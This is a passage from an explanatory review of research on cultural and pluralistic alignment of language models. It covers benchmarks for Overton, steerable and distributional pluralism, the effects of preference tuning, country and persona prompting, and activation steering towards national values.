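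The reference perspectives are a weakness because Fu and colleagues took them from ValuePrism, a dataset that a language model generated and people then reviewed. They acknowledge that it may favour the values of majority groups. Their results therefore show that a model can learn to cover the considerations another model listed, but not that people who hold the various views would recognise their views in the response.

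*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures Overton pluralism by asking people how well models' responses represent their views. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well responses from eight models represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, and its coverage is the share of viewpoints it covers.

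The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so they left out most of the Overton window. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.17. Even when the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score was only 0.69.

This measure gives every viewpoint the same weight. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control, so a response covering one held by 61% of participants and another held by 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. They also report a version weighted by popularity, which would give the same response about 0.66. A model that covered only the largest viewpoint on each question would have scored 0.52 on the weighted version, and seven of the eight models scored lower. The researchers suggest that members of a large group may disagree about whether a response represents them, which makes an average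 of 4 harder to reach.

The eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Fu and colleagues ran an adjusted version of the benchmark with a language model in place of the human raters, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. A model's ratings can't fully replace people's, but the result gives little reason to think the next generation of models closed the gap.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's free-form responses into separate claims and checks how many a model covers. Coverage fell when the model was told the user's own belief. An accountant who says he's sure he did nothing wrong may therefore hear fewer objections than a guest who asks neutrally.

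### Speaking for someone in particular

Most attempts to make models culturally adaptable aim at steerable pluralism. The most common method is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. To judge the result, researchers can ask human raters whether an answer reflects the attribute the model was asked to reflect, or train a model to score this.

They can also compare the answer with survey data. In one *Modular Pluralism* test, a model had to give the most common answer among an American demographic group, such as people of a certain religion or income. Community models raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.4%, and that of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, from 44.8% to 50.8%. These gains are modest, and the measure is undemanding because a model could score 100% by attributing the majority opinion to everyone in a group, even where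 45% of them disagree.

### Matching a spread of answers

To check for distributional pluralism, a researcher needs to measure the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the population's. The simplest measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares for each answer. If the town splits 60–40 against the accountant and the model splits 80–20, the distance is (20 + 20) / 2 = 20 points, or 0.2. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common.

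Jensen–Shannon distance also runs from 0 to 1 (with logarithms to base 2), but compares each distribution with the average of the two. In this example it is about 0.19. Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes omissions more heavily, and becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give. Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the options, so on a ten-point scale a shift from 9 to 10 counts much less than a shift from 1 to 10.

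There are several ways to read a model's distribution, and they can give different results. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared looking up the probability the model gives each answer letter, having it write 30 answers in a row as if it were sampling people, and asking it to state the percentages. In a simple check, models were told how often a biased coin comes up heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities they gave "heads" and "tails" were badly off, even though the prompt contained the right figure. The sequences and the stated percentages were much closer.

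The pattern was similar for real opinions. The researchers used American surveys, cross-national surveys and people's ratings of how likely they were to read various books. They measured error as total variation distance, averaged over groups and questions, so lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote sequences and 0.55 on its raw answer probabilities. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have scored 0.36, so GPT-4 could describe a group's opinions moderately well, but its raw answer probabilities were less accurate than a uniform guess. Anthropic's Opus had the largest gap between stating percentages and writing sequences, with an error 44% higher for sequences.

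Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but anyone testing them has to allow for it. A model might correctly report that 60% of the town condemns the accountant and still condemn him on almost every run, which would not meet Sorensen and colleagues' definition of distributional pluralism.

### Does preference tuning narrow the range?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that tuning on human preferences makes distributional pluralism worse. In pretraining, a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often people write each thing, so if 60% of writers condemn the accountant, the model should give condemnation a probability of 60%. Preference tuning rewards the answers that annotators like and doesn't push the model towards those proportions.

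Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of several models, before and after tuning, with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany. After tuning, almost every model's answers were further from people's. The Jensen–Shannon distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Google's Gemma 7B. Japanese and American respondents were only 0.26 apart, so even the best untuned model was further from Japanese opinion than Americans were. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the tuned version came closer. The researchers advise caution about that result because they couldn't confirm how OpenAI had produced the versions it offered.

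Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) replied in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that the variety that seems to disappear with tuning may still be there. They compared the small Llama 2 model with its tuned chat version on open-ended and controversial questions, sampling five responses to each. The chat version's responses were more alike. On the controversial questions, they were also about eleven times as long, and many more of them presented both sides, whereas the untuned model mostly argued for one. Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning gathers views that were spread over many short responses into a single long one. The untuned responses sometimes contained material that the tuned ones lacked, but it was usually unhelpful.

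The two findings are compatible. Lake and colleagues agree that tuning reduced distributional pluralism, but argue that it increased Overton pluralism. They have some evidence for the increase, but it is limited. They tested whether views had survived tuning on yes-or-no questions, where a response only has to include two sides, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such questions are unrealistic. They also had GPT-4 judge what was helpful, and it might mark down an unusual view that some people sincerely hold. The eight tuned models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested covered well under half of people's viewpoints. The untuned versions weren't tested, so this doesn't prove that tuning removed the rest, but it suggests that long answers leave out many viewpoints.

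Developers may be able to undo some of the narrowing. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) first tested whether models could use examples in the prompt, such as one person's earlier survey answers, to predict what came next. They found more evidence of the problem, since ordinary tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven.

Their data came from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys and random draws from numerical distributions. They trained untuned models on part of the data and kept the rest, which came from separate sources, for testing. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order, and the model is trained only on its errors in predicting the outputs. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by matching its probabilities to how often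 each output really occurs. After each further output, it does best by adjusting those probabilities to the particular person or source.

One of the held-out tests used individual answers to the World Values Survey. For Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 42.6% after Spectrum Tuning, 42.1% for the untuned model and 40.4% for Google's tuned version. Their losses, which penalise confident mistakes heavily, differed much more, at 1.36, 1.50 and 4.10 respectively. Google's version was only slightly less accurate, but it assigned far too much probability to its predictions. Spectrum Tuning also generally improved the match with human distributions on held-out data.

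### From answers to features

A model can match people's verdicts perfectly and still give very different reasons for them. The following table shows results from an imaginary study in which townspeople and a model both hear about the dinner, judge the accountant and explain their judgement in their own words.

| | Townspeople | Model's answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn the accountant | 60% | 60% | 0 |
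| Mention the uncle's standing | 70% | 15% | 55 |
| Mention the cousin's need | 20% | 80% | 60 |

The total variation distance between the verdicts is 0. One person can mention both features or neither, so each feature row is its own yes-or-no distribution, and the distance is the difference between the two percentages. The mean gap is (55 + 60) / 2 = 57.5 points. The model's condemnation of the accountant might rest mainly on the risk that a quarrel would put guests off giving to the cousin, while the townspeople condemn him for humiliating his uncle.

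Sorensen and colleagues' notation doesn't restrict y to verdicts or opinions, so all three definitions could apply to features. Researchers usually apply them to answers, with partial exceptions. The coverage scores for Modular Pluralism and for Fu and colleagues' method use ValuePrism's lists of values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, so they already concern considerations more than verdicts, although these lists don't come from asking people what they noticed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses Overton scores for the values that models mention in clinical decisions. Coverage averaged 0.85 when weighted by physicians' own choices.

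For Overton pluralism, W(x) would contain the features that a significant share of people raise, and a good response would mention them all. But mentioning every feature doesn't reproduce how often people notice each one. Suppose the model in the table learned to mention both the uncle's standing and the cousin's need in every answer. It would cover both features perfectly, but its rate of mention would be 30 points too high for the uncle's standing and 80 points too high for the cousin's need. The mean gap would be 55 points, only slightly smaller than before.

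The definition of steerable pluralism sets too weak a test for individual answers. An answer about the cousin's need is consistent with the town's culture, since a fifth of townspeople mention it. Every answer the model gives could pass that test, and the overall pattern of answers could still be wrong.

Of the three, distributional pluralism best fits noticing, because a culture's pattern of noticing is a matter of how often its members notice each feature. To test for it, a researcher would ask a sample of people an open question, ask the model the same question many times, and compare how often each feature came up. The main obstacle is a lack of data. Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people give each response.

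*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a similar comparison for book reviews. Majer and co-authors identified the aspects of a book that reviewers discuss, then compared a model's reviews with equally large held-out samples of human reviews. A human sample is a sensible benchmark because two groups of townspeople wouldn't produce identical percentages either.

A study of the dinner would need to control for length. If the model writes four paragraphs where a guest says two sentences, it will mention more features just because its answer is longer. A researcher could limit both to the same length, or count only the first feature each one mentions.

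It would be easier to ask the model what share of townspeople would mention the uncle's standing. Meister and colleagues' results suggest that it might estimate that share better than it could reproduce it in its own answers. But the question already mentions the uncle's standing, so a good estimate wouldn't show that the model would have brought it up unprompted.

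## How well does it work to name a culture or persona in the prompt?

Telling a language model which country to answer for usually brings its survey answers closer to those of people in that country. The improvement can be very large for countries whose values are far from the model's default. But a gap usually remains, and naming a country that the default already resembles can make the answers less accurate.

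Prompting is the easiest way to steer a model because it requires no training data or access to the weights.

### What the prompts look like

The simplest cultural prompt gives the model only a nationality. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) sought Thai answers by telling the model "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". They then gave it a survey question and asked for a number from the answer scale, without an explanation.

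Persona prompting adds more detail. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) based personas on real respondents to the World Values Survey in Egypt and the United States. In one prompt, they asked the model to imagine being a married, lower-middle-class man of 46 from Fayoum, Egypt, with higher education. They also told it that other people would read its answer and that it should convince them such a man had chosen it.

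A researcher can also leave out the identity and ask the question in the culture's main language. The idea is that a model asked in Arabic will draw more on what it learned from Arabic text.

AlKhamissi and colleagues devised anthropological prompting, which puts a short lesson in anthropological method before the persona. The lesson states that members of a group and outsiders think about a question differently, and that no culture is better than another. It also lists things that affect people's answers, including kinship networks, income, age, personal experience and the exact wording of the question. The model must then write a paragraph applying these ideas before it chooses an option. For the man from Fayoum, the paragraph might discuss how his income and his relatives' expectations affect his answer.

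### The GPT models on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues posted their study in 2023 and later extended it to newer models. It covers five versions of OpenAI's GPT, released between May 2020 and May 2024. The researchers asked each version the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and compared its position on the map with those of 107 countries and territories. They tried only one wording of the prompt on GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try more. For the other four versions, they averaged the results over ten wordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen".

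The distance between a model and a country is the straight-line distance between their points on the map. With no country in the prompt, all five versions were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five versions leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time.

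| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that improved can be misleading on its own. Naming the country helped GPT-3 with four countries in five and GPT-4o with fewer, but it reduced the mean distance by only 0.28 for GPT-3, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's remaining mean distance of 1.57 is large, roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

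The results varied widely by country. GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

Naming Finland moved the model's answers by at least 2.43 − 0.20 = 2.23 units, when a move of 0.20 would have been enough to match Finland's. Perhaps the model exaggerated whatever it associates with Finland, but the distances alone can't confirm this because they don't give the direction of the move. A user in Jordan had a lot to gain from naming the country, while a user in Finland would have done better to leave it out.

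The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model could match a country's position with the wrong combination of answers. Tao and colleagues also set the model to always give its most likely answer, which means they measured one typical respondent per country and not the spread of opinion within it.

### Letting a program write the prompt

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on five open-weight models. Without a country in the prompt, these models also clustered towards the self-expression side of the map. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name reduced the mean distance for all five.

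The researchers then tried to find a better instruction automatically with the software framework DSPy. A second model suggests possible instructions. The model under test answers the ten questions under each instruction for a set of countries, and the program measures how far the model's answers are from those countries' real positions. It looks for the instruction with the lowest mean distance across the countries. To check whether the chosen instructions also worked for countries not used to select them, Eren and colleagues divided the countries into five groups and tested each group with instructions selected on the other four.

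The table gives mean distances, with the optimised results from the more successful of two search methods and a large proposer.

| Model | No country named | Country named by hand | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

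Optimising the prompt helped four of the models, Llama 4 most of all, but Llama 3.3 did best with the plain sentence. The quality of the proposer also mattered. With a very small proposer, the same search left Gemma 3 at 2.18, slightly worse than with the prompt written by hand.

Testing on new countries was sensible, but every test used the same ten questions and the same distance measure that the program had been minimising. An instruction could therefore produce the right map coordinates without being much use for anything else. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance on the map doesn't necessarily make a model's open-ended writing more culturally appropriate.

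### Answering as someone, or predicting their answer

Naming a country also shifts the answers of more recent proprietary models. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey designed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. By default, most of the models were closest to the United States. Naming one of six countries moved seven of the eight closer to the expected culture, but the models had difficulty matching Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

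*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of naming a country in the prompt. The study used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairings of language and country, such as Arabic with Jordan and Spanish with Mexico. Each model received each question in the local language in four forms. One did not mention a country. For Jordan, the others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

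The researchers scored each prompt as d(B, H) − d(R, H), where d is a distance from 0 to 1, B is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, and R is its answer to the prompt being tested. H is the distribution of answers from people in the country the prompt names or, if it names none, from everyone who took the survey in the prompt's language. A positive score means that the prompt brought the model's answer closer to theirs.

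| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models and made almost no difference to Claude. It reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from people's answers by about a fifth, from 0.343. Gemini's slightly higher score is less reliable because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions in that form, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

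A prompt can also change a model's answers a great deal without bringing them much closer to people's answers. The prediction prompt moved Claude's answers by 0.209 on average, but only 0.019 closer to people's.

As in Tao and colleagues' study, the gains were largest for countries that differ most from the default. The models did well on Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Every model did badly on Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its ordinary answers in English.

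The results also depended on the topic of the question. GPT-5.4 improved most on religion and science, and ranked countries by religiousness roughly correctly. It did much worse on trust in institutions, where it greatly overestimated how much people in India trust them and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than finer distinctions.

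### The country's language or its name

Switching language clearly changes a model's answers, but it is less certain whether it changes them in the right direction. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language, but could express different ones when asked the same question in another.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with 303 pairs of survey respondents, one Egyptian and one American, who matched on everything recorded except where they lived. They gave the model each person's description and compared its answers with that person's, leaving out questions that both members of a pair had answered identically. Their main score gives partial credit on ordered scales. An answer that is m steps off on a scale with k options scores 1 − m/(k − 1), so an answer one step off on a five-point scale scores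 0.75.

With GPT-3.5, the average score for Egyptians rose from 47.1% in English to 50.2% in Arabic, and the score for Americans was about two points higher in English than in Arabic. Even in Arabic, GPT-3.5 matched Americans better than Egyptians, by almost 14 points. With Llama 2, which was trained on little Arabic, switching from English to Arabic reduced the Egyptian score from 48.0% to 44.7%.

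The researchers used Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians don't speak in daily life, and suggest that Egyptian dialect might work better with a model trained on enough of it.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey questions to ten models in eleven languages. Naming the culture improved the match with people's answers more than switching to their language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Wedgwood and colleagues similarly found that asking in the local language alone moved three of their four models slightly further from the answers of people who had taken the survey in that language.

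Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found that language could even weaken the effect of naming a country. They tested JEV, a model released in September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. They had it answer Hofstede's questions as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched for age and sex, and also without a persona.

Asseri and Asseri measured where JEV's answers without a persona fell on a line from its average American persona to its average Saudi one. They were 8% of the way towards the Saudi end in English and 6% in Arabic, so asking in Arabic did not make the default more Saudi. In English, changing the persona from American to Saudi moved the answers by 87% of the published difference between the countries, but in Arabic it moved them by only 62%. Most of this drop seemed to come from the language of the questions rather than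 the language of the persona. JEV's developer says the model was trained mainly on English and is less accurate in other languages.

Language may matter more when a model has to respond to a situation. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated a friend's depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when they read the same information in English instead of Chinese. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people. This task is closer to a real situation than a survey question is, but the study measured the models' assessments and advice, which don't show what they noticed about the friend.

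### Stereotypes

Critics of cultural prompting worry that a country's name produces a stereotype of its people. The JEV results provide some evidence for this. Hofstede's published scores put Saudi Arabia 16 points below the United States on indulgence, which concerns how freely people enjoy themselves, while JEV's Saudi personas were 43 points lower than its American ones. On long-term orientation, the published Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American one, but JEV's was 33 points lower. National pride and the importance of doing a friend a service count as signs of a short-term outlook on the questionnaire, and JEV's Saudi personas gave more weight to both.

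These errors explain how the answers could cover 87% of the published difference and still be badly wrong. For example, two countries might differ by 10 points on one scale and not at all on another. A model that puts them 9 points apart on the first and 6 on the second covers 90% of the difference, but its overall error is √(1² + 6²) ≈ 6.1 points, or 61% of the difference. JEV's overall error in English was 62%, where 0% would be perfect and 100% is the error from giving both countries identical answers. Some of that error may come from the benchmark, because the published Saudi and American scores come from different periods and versions of the survey.

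Stereotypes can affect a model's reasons as well as its answers. Wedgwood and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Esin Durmus and her co-authors found that asking models to answer for a country could produce stereotyped justifications. This is a particular problem for studying moral noticing, because a model could correctly say that people in the uncle's town would condemn his nephew but explain it with a cliché about family honour that nobody there would mention.

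### Variation within a country

A country label may also make a model's answers too uniform. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models used in place of human participants can understate the differences within a group. A prompt that asks for an "average" person seems especially likely to have this effect.

We can't tell from most of the studies here how much variation prompting removes. Wedgwood and colleagues compared the models with the full distribution of people's answers, but their 21,008 responses work out to one for each combination of model, prompt, question and country. They therefore measured how far a single answer was from a population's spread, not whether the model's answers had a similar spread.

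This way of scoring can even favour uniform answers. Suppose that 60% of the town condemns the accountant and 40% doesn't. An answer that condemns him is 0.4 from the town's distribution, and one that doesn't is 0.6 away. A model that condemned him every time would have an average distance of 0.4. A model that condemned him on 60% of runs would reproduce the town's opinions exactly but score worse, with an average distance of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. So the gains from asking for a prediction may only mean that the models got better at finding the most typical answer.

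One reply is that researchers can put the variation into the prompts. They can describe a hundred Egyptians with the same mix of regions, classes and generations as the population, instead of asking one "person from Egypt" a hundred times. This could recover differences between those groups, but not disagreement among people who fit the same description.

Naming a culture or persona only works if the model portrays each kind of person reasonably well. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that, on average, their four models matched people of higher social class and education better than poorer and less educated people. The models also matched men better than women, and older people better than younger ones.

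Anthropological prompting reduced the differences by class and education. For Egyptians as a whole, it raised GPT-3.5's score in English from 48.3% to 51.0%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the real person's from 24.4% to 28.4%. It did this with one response per question, while the ordinary persona prompt had the advantage of a majority vote over five. These gains are useful, but most answers still didn't match.

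It isn't clear whether the gain came from the anthropology, because the anthropological prompt also required a paragraph of reasoning before the answer, while the ordinary prompt asked for an answer without comment. A prompt that asked for reasoning but left out the lesson in method would have shown how much each part contributed. Newer models often reason before they answer anyway, so they may gain less from the anthropological prompt.

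### What other details do

A drawback of richer personas is that every detail can shift the answers, even one the researcher added only for realism. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, assigned five open-weight models 234 occupations instead of nationalities and asked them the ten questions behind the cultural map. A typical prompt began "You are an average human being working as an accountant".

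Most of the answers stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map, but their position within it varied with the occupation. Answers for accounting, insurance and cybersecurity jobs shifted towards the secular end and the Confucian countries. Those for designers and counsellors were near Protestant Europe, and those for pastors moved well towards the traditional end. A prompt describing a guest as "an accountant from the uncle's town" would therefore give the model two cues about his values, though the researcher might have intended only one.

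The study shows that models respond to an occupation, but not whether they respond accurately, because the researchers had no survey of each occupation to compare with. They also used ChatGPT to draw up the list of jobs. The differences between occupations aren't necessarily errors, since real pastors presumably hold more traditional values than real accountants.

Age raises the same difficulty. Asseri and Asseri found that changing a persona's age shifted JEV's answers about as much as changing its nationality, and that changing its sex had a larger effect on Saudi personas than on American ones. Age is relevant, since the uncle and his nephew may disagree mainly because of it. But the benchmark had only national scores, so they couldn't tell whether the effects of age and sex were the right size.

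The way a prompt introduces a persona also matters. Marlene Lutz and her co-authors found that different formats changed how stereotyped and how varied a model's responses were, and how well they matched surveys, according to Eren, Brennen and colleagues.

Naming a person's values may be more reliable than leaving the model to infer them from demographic details. Naama Rozen and her co-authors found that generic prompts produced personas whose values didn't fit together consistently. When the prompt specified values, a persona's values related to each other more as they do in people. But a researcher who tells the model that a persona cares about tradition has supplied part of what she wanted to find out.

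### What a country label can tell a model to notice

None of these experiments asked a model what stood out in a situation, so any conclusion about noticing is inferred from survey answers. Models seem to associate countries with broad differences in religion and in attitudes to gender and work. A model told that the dinner took place in Jordan might be more likely to mention that a younger man had corrected an older one, which some of the guests would also notice.

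A broad value doesn't determine which feature of a situation a person notices, as the example of the couple at the dinner showed. A model couldn't use the share of people in their country who endorse respect for elders to predict whether a guest would mention the order of age or the uncle's embarrassment.

Local beliefs can be just as important. People in Bhubaneswar treated a widow eating fish as a moral matter because of what they believed fish does. People in many other parts of India may not share that belief. If the prompt names only the country, a model might not connect the belief with a meal, even if it has read about it.

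A label also doesn't specify how common each reaction is. If a model's answers are all based on one picture of the town, they may always mention the uncle's embarrassment and never the inaccurate sum, even if some townspeople would bring up the sum. A set of varied personas might do better, but only if the model can predict which kinds of people tend to notice the sum.

Wedgwood and colleagues' prediction prompt could easily be turned into an open question, such as what a guest from the town would say afterwards about the dinner. Anthropological prompting would need more changes, because it directs the model to the circumstances of the person answering. Telling a model that a guest is a lower-middle-class man of 46 from Fayoum might help it guess his opinions, but it would still have to work out what he would notice when the nephew spoke up.

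## Can a model be steered towards a culture by adjusting it while it runs?

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or relying only on a description of the culture. In some tests, this brings the model's answers much closer to those of people in a country than a prompt does, but it is less clear that the improvement reflects anything specific to that country. Researchers also choose the options and values in advance, so these methods affect how a model weighs considerations more than which ones it would raise.

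### Adding a direction to the internal states

As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works from. In activation steering, researchers add another list of numbers to this state to shift the output. To find these numbers, they run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, subtract one hidden state from the other, and average the differences over many pairs. Whatever the paired texts have in common cancels out, so the average should represent the way they differ.

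Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found directions for the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They had a language model turn the ten survey questions behind the map into dilemmas about family, work and the law. For the question about how important religion is, for example, one scenario describes a company that may replace its religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. They used 300 scenarios to find the directions and another 300 for testing.

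To find the secular direction, Dang and colleagues ran the model on each scenario followed by the secular option, and again with the traditional one. The direction at each layer is v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻), where n is the number of scenarios and a⁺ and a⁻ are the hidden states for the secular and traditional options. When the model answers a new scenario, they replace the hidden state h with h + αv. The strength, α, determines how far the answers move, and a negative value moves them towards the traditional end. They tried each layer separately and steered the four that had the strongest and most consistent effect.

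None of these scenarios names a country, so the directions represent values rather than cultures. For each country, the researchers choose the strength that brings the model closest to that country's real position on the map. In the most successful version, they also put a profile of the country's average survey answers in the prompt. The table gives distances from the real position for two of the four countries they tested.

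| Model and country | No steering | Profile in prompt | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B, India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

Adding steering to the prompt usually helped a lot, although Llama barely moved and Gemma was closer to Denmark with the profile alone. General ability declined somewhat. Gemma's accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions fell from 60.8% to 53.6%, but the profile alone accounted for more than half of that drop.

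Both the profile and the strength come from the survey that defines the target. The results therefore show that settings fitted to a country's survey position carry over to new scenarios, but not that the model derived anything about the country independently.

The scenarios are closer to real situations than survey questions, but they don't always measure the same values. Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 Vietnamese participants and found that survey answers correlated significantly with scenario choices on six of the ten topics, including trust, where the correlation was negative.

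A direction may also represent something other than the intended value. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers labelled A, B and C. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions. On this dataset, steering mostly pushed the model towards the old letter, even though it now stood for a different answer. On another dataset of social judgements, steering followed the answer's meaning.

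Dang and colleagues assigned the letters at random, so a preference for one letter should largely cancel out in their results. But Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of steering. All the distances in the table come from choices between A and B, so they may not predict what the steered models would write about the dinner.

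### Moving one axis moves the other

Dang and colleagues found that steering a model towards secular values also shifted it along the survival–self-expression axis, an effect they call entanglement. They measure it by dividing the movement along the unintended axis by the movement along the intended one, so 0 would mean no unintended movement. With steering alone, the ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen.

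Entanglement between the two axes limits which cultures the method can match. The models start out both secular and self-expressive. Japan is also secular but less self-expressive, so a model has to move along only one axis to match it. Steering the model towards survival values would also make it more traditional, and so less like Japan. Entanglement does less harm when the target country is both more traditional and more survival-oriented than the model.

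A developer could try to cancel the side effect by steering along both axes at once. Suppose the ratio is 0.75 in both directions and the effects add together. To move the model one unit along the first axis and none along the second, the developer would need to push 2.29 units along the first and 1.71 units in the opposite direction along the second. That may not be possible, because the effect of steering levelled off at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6, and stronger steering made the text less fluent.

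Adding the country profile to the prompt reduced Llama's ratio to 0.53 but made little difference to Gemma's. In workplace scenarios, the ratio was at least 0.80 for all three models even with the profile.

Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474. The models may therefore have learned a real pattern. But at that correlation, one axis accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other, so many countries don't fit the pattern. A method that moves both axes together will tend to get those countries wrong.

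Even if the axes were perfectly separate, steering along them would be too broad for the dinner example. Suppose a developer wants a model to give more weight to the fact that a younger man corrected an older one. The closest match is the traditional end of the map, which combines respect for authority with religion, national pride and disapproval of abortion. Steering towards it would change the model's answers on all of these and, because the axes are entangled, would probably also make the model express more distrust of strangers.

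Narrower directions might help. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a separate direction for each value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's classification, such as tradition and benevolence. To target two values, the program adds their directions, though this would presumably add their side effects too. A direction could also represent a model's sensitivity to context, which is closer to noticing than a position on a value scale.

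### Correcting a choice with a panel of personas

Activation steering requires a model's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISCA, a method that needs only the probabilities a model gives to the answers A and B.

They tested it on MultiTP, a multilingual set of trolley problems that Zhijing Jin and co-authors published in 2025. MultiTP builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare. In each dilemma, the car can spare one of two groups, which differ in a single attribute: species, sex, age, fitness, social status or number of people. For each attribute, the benchmark records how often a model spares a particular group, such as the younger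 one for age. Researchers compare the six resulting rates with those of people in a given country.

The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the two sets of rates. If people spare the younger group 70% of the time, the model spares it 50% of the time, and all the other rates match, the score is 0.2.

DISCA corrects the model's choice in these steps:

1. The model answers the dilemma without a persona, and then as a young, a middle-aged and an older person from the country and as its average citizen. The persona descriptions come from World Values Survey averages.
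2. For each answer, the program records how strongly the model leans towards B over A. It repeats this with the options swapped, which cancels any preference for a letter.
3. The program averages the four personas' leanings. The difference between this average and the leaning without a persona is the proposed correction.
4. It adjusts the correction to allow for disagreement among the personas, and then blends the result with a running average of its earlier results for that country.

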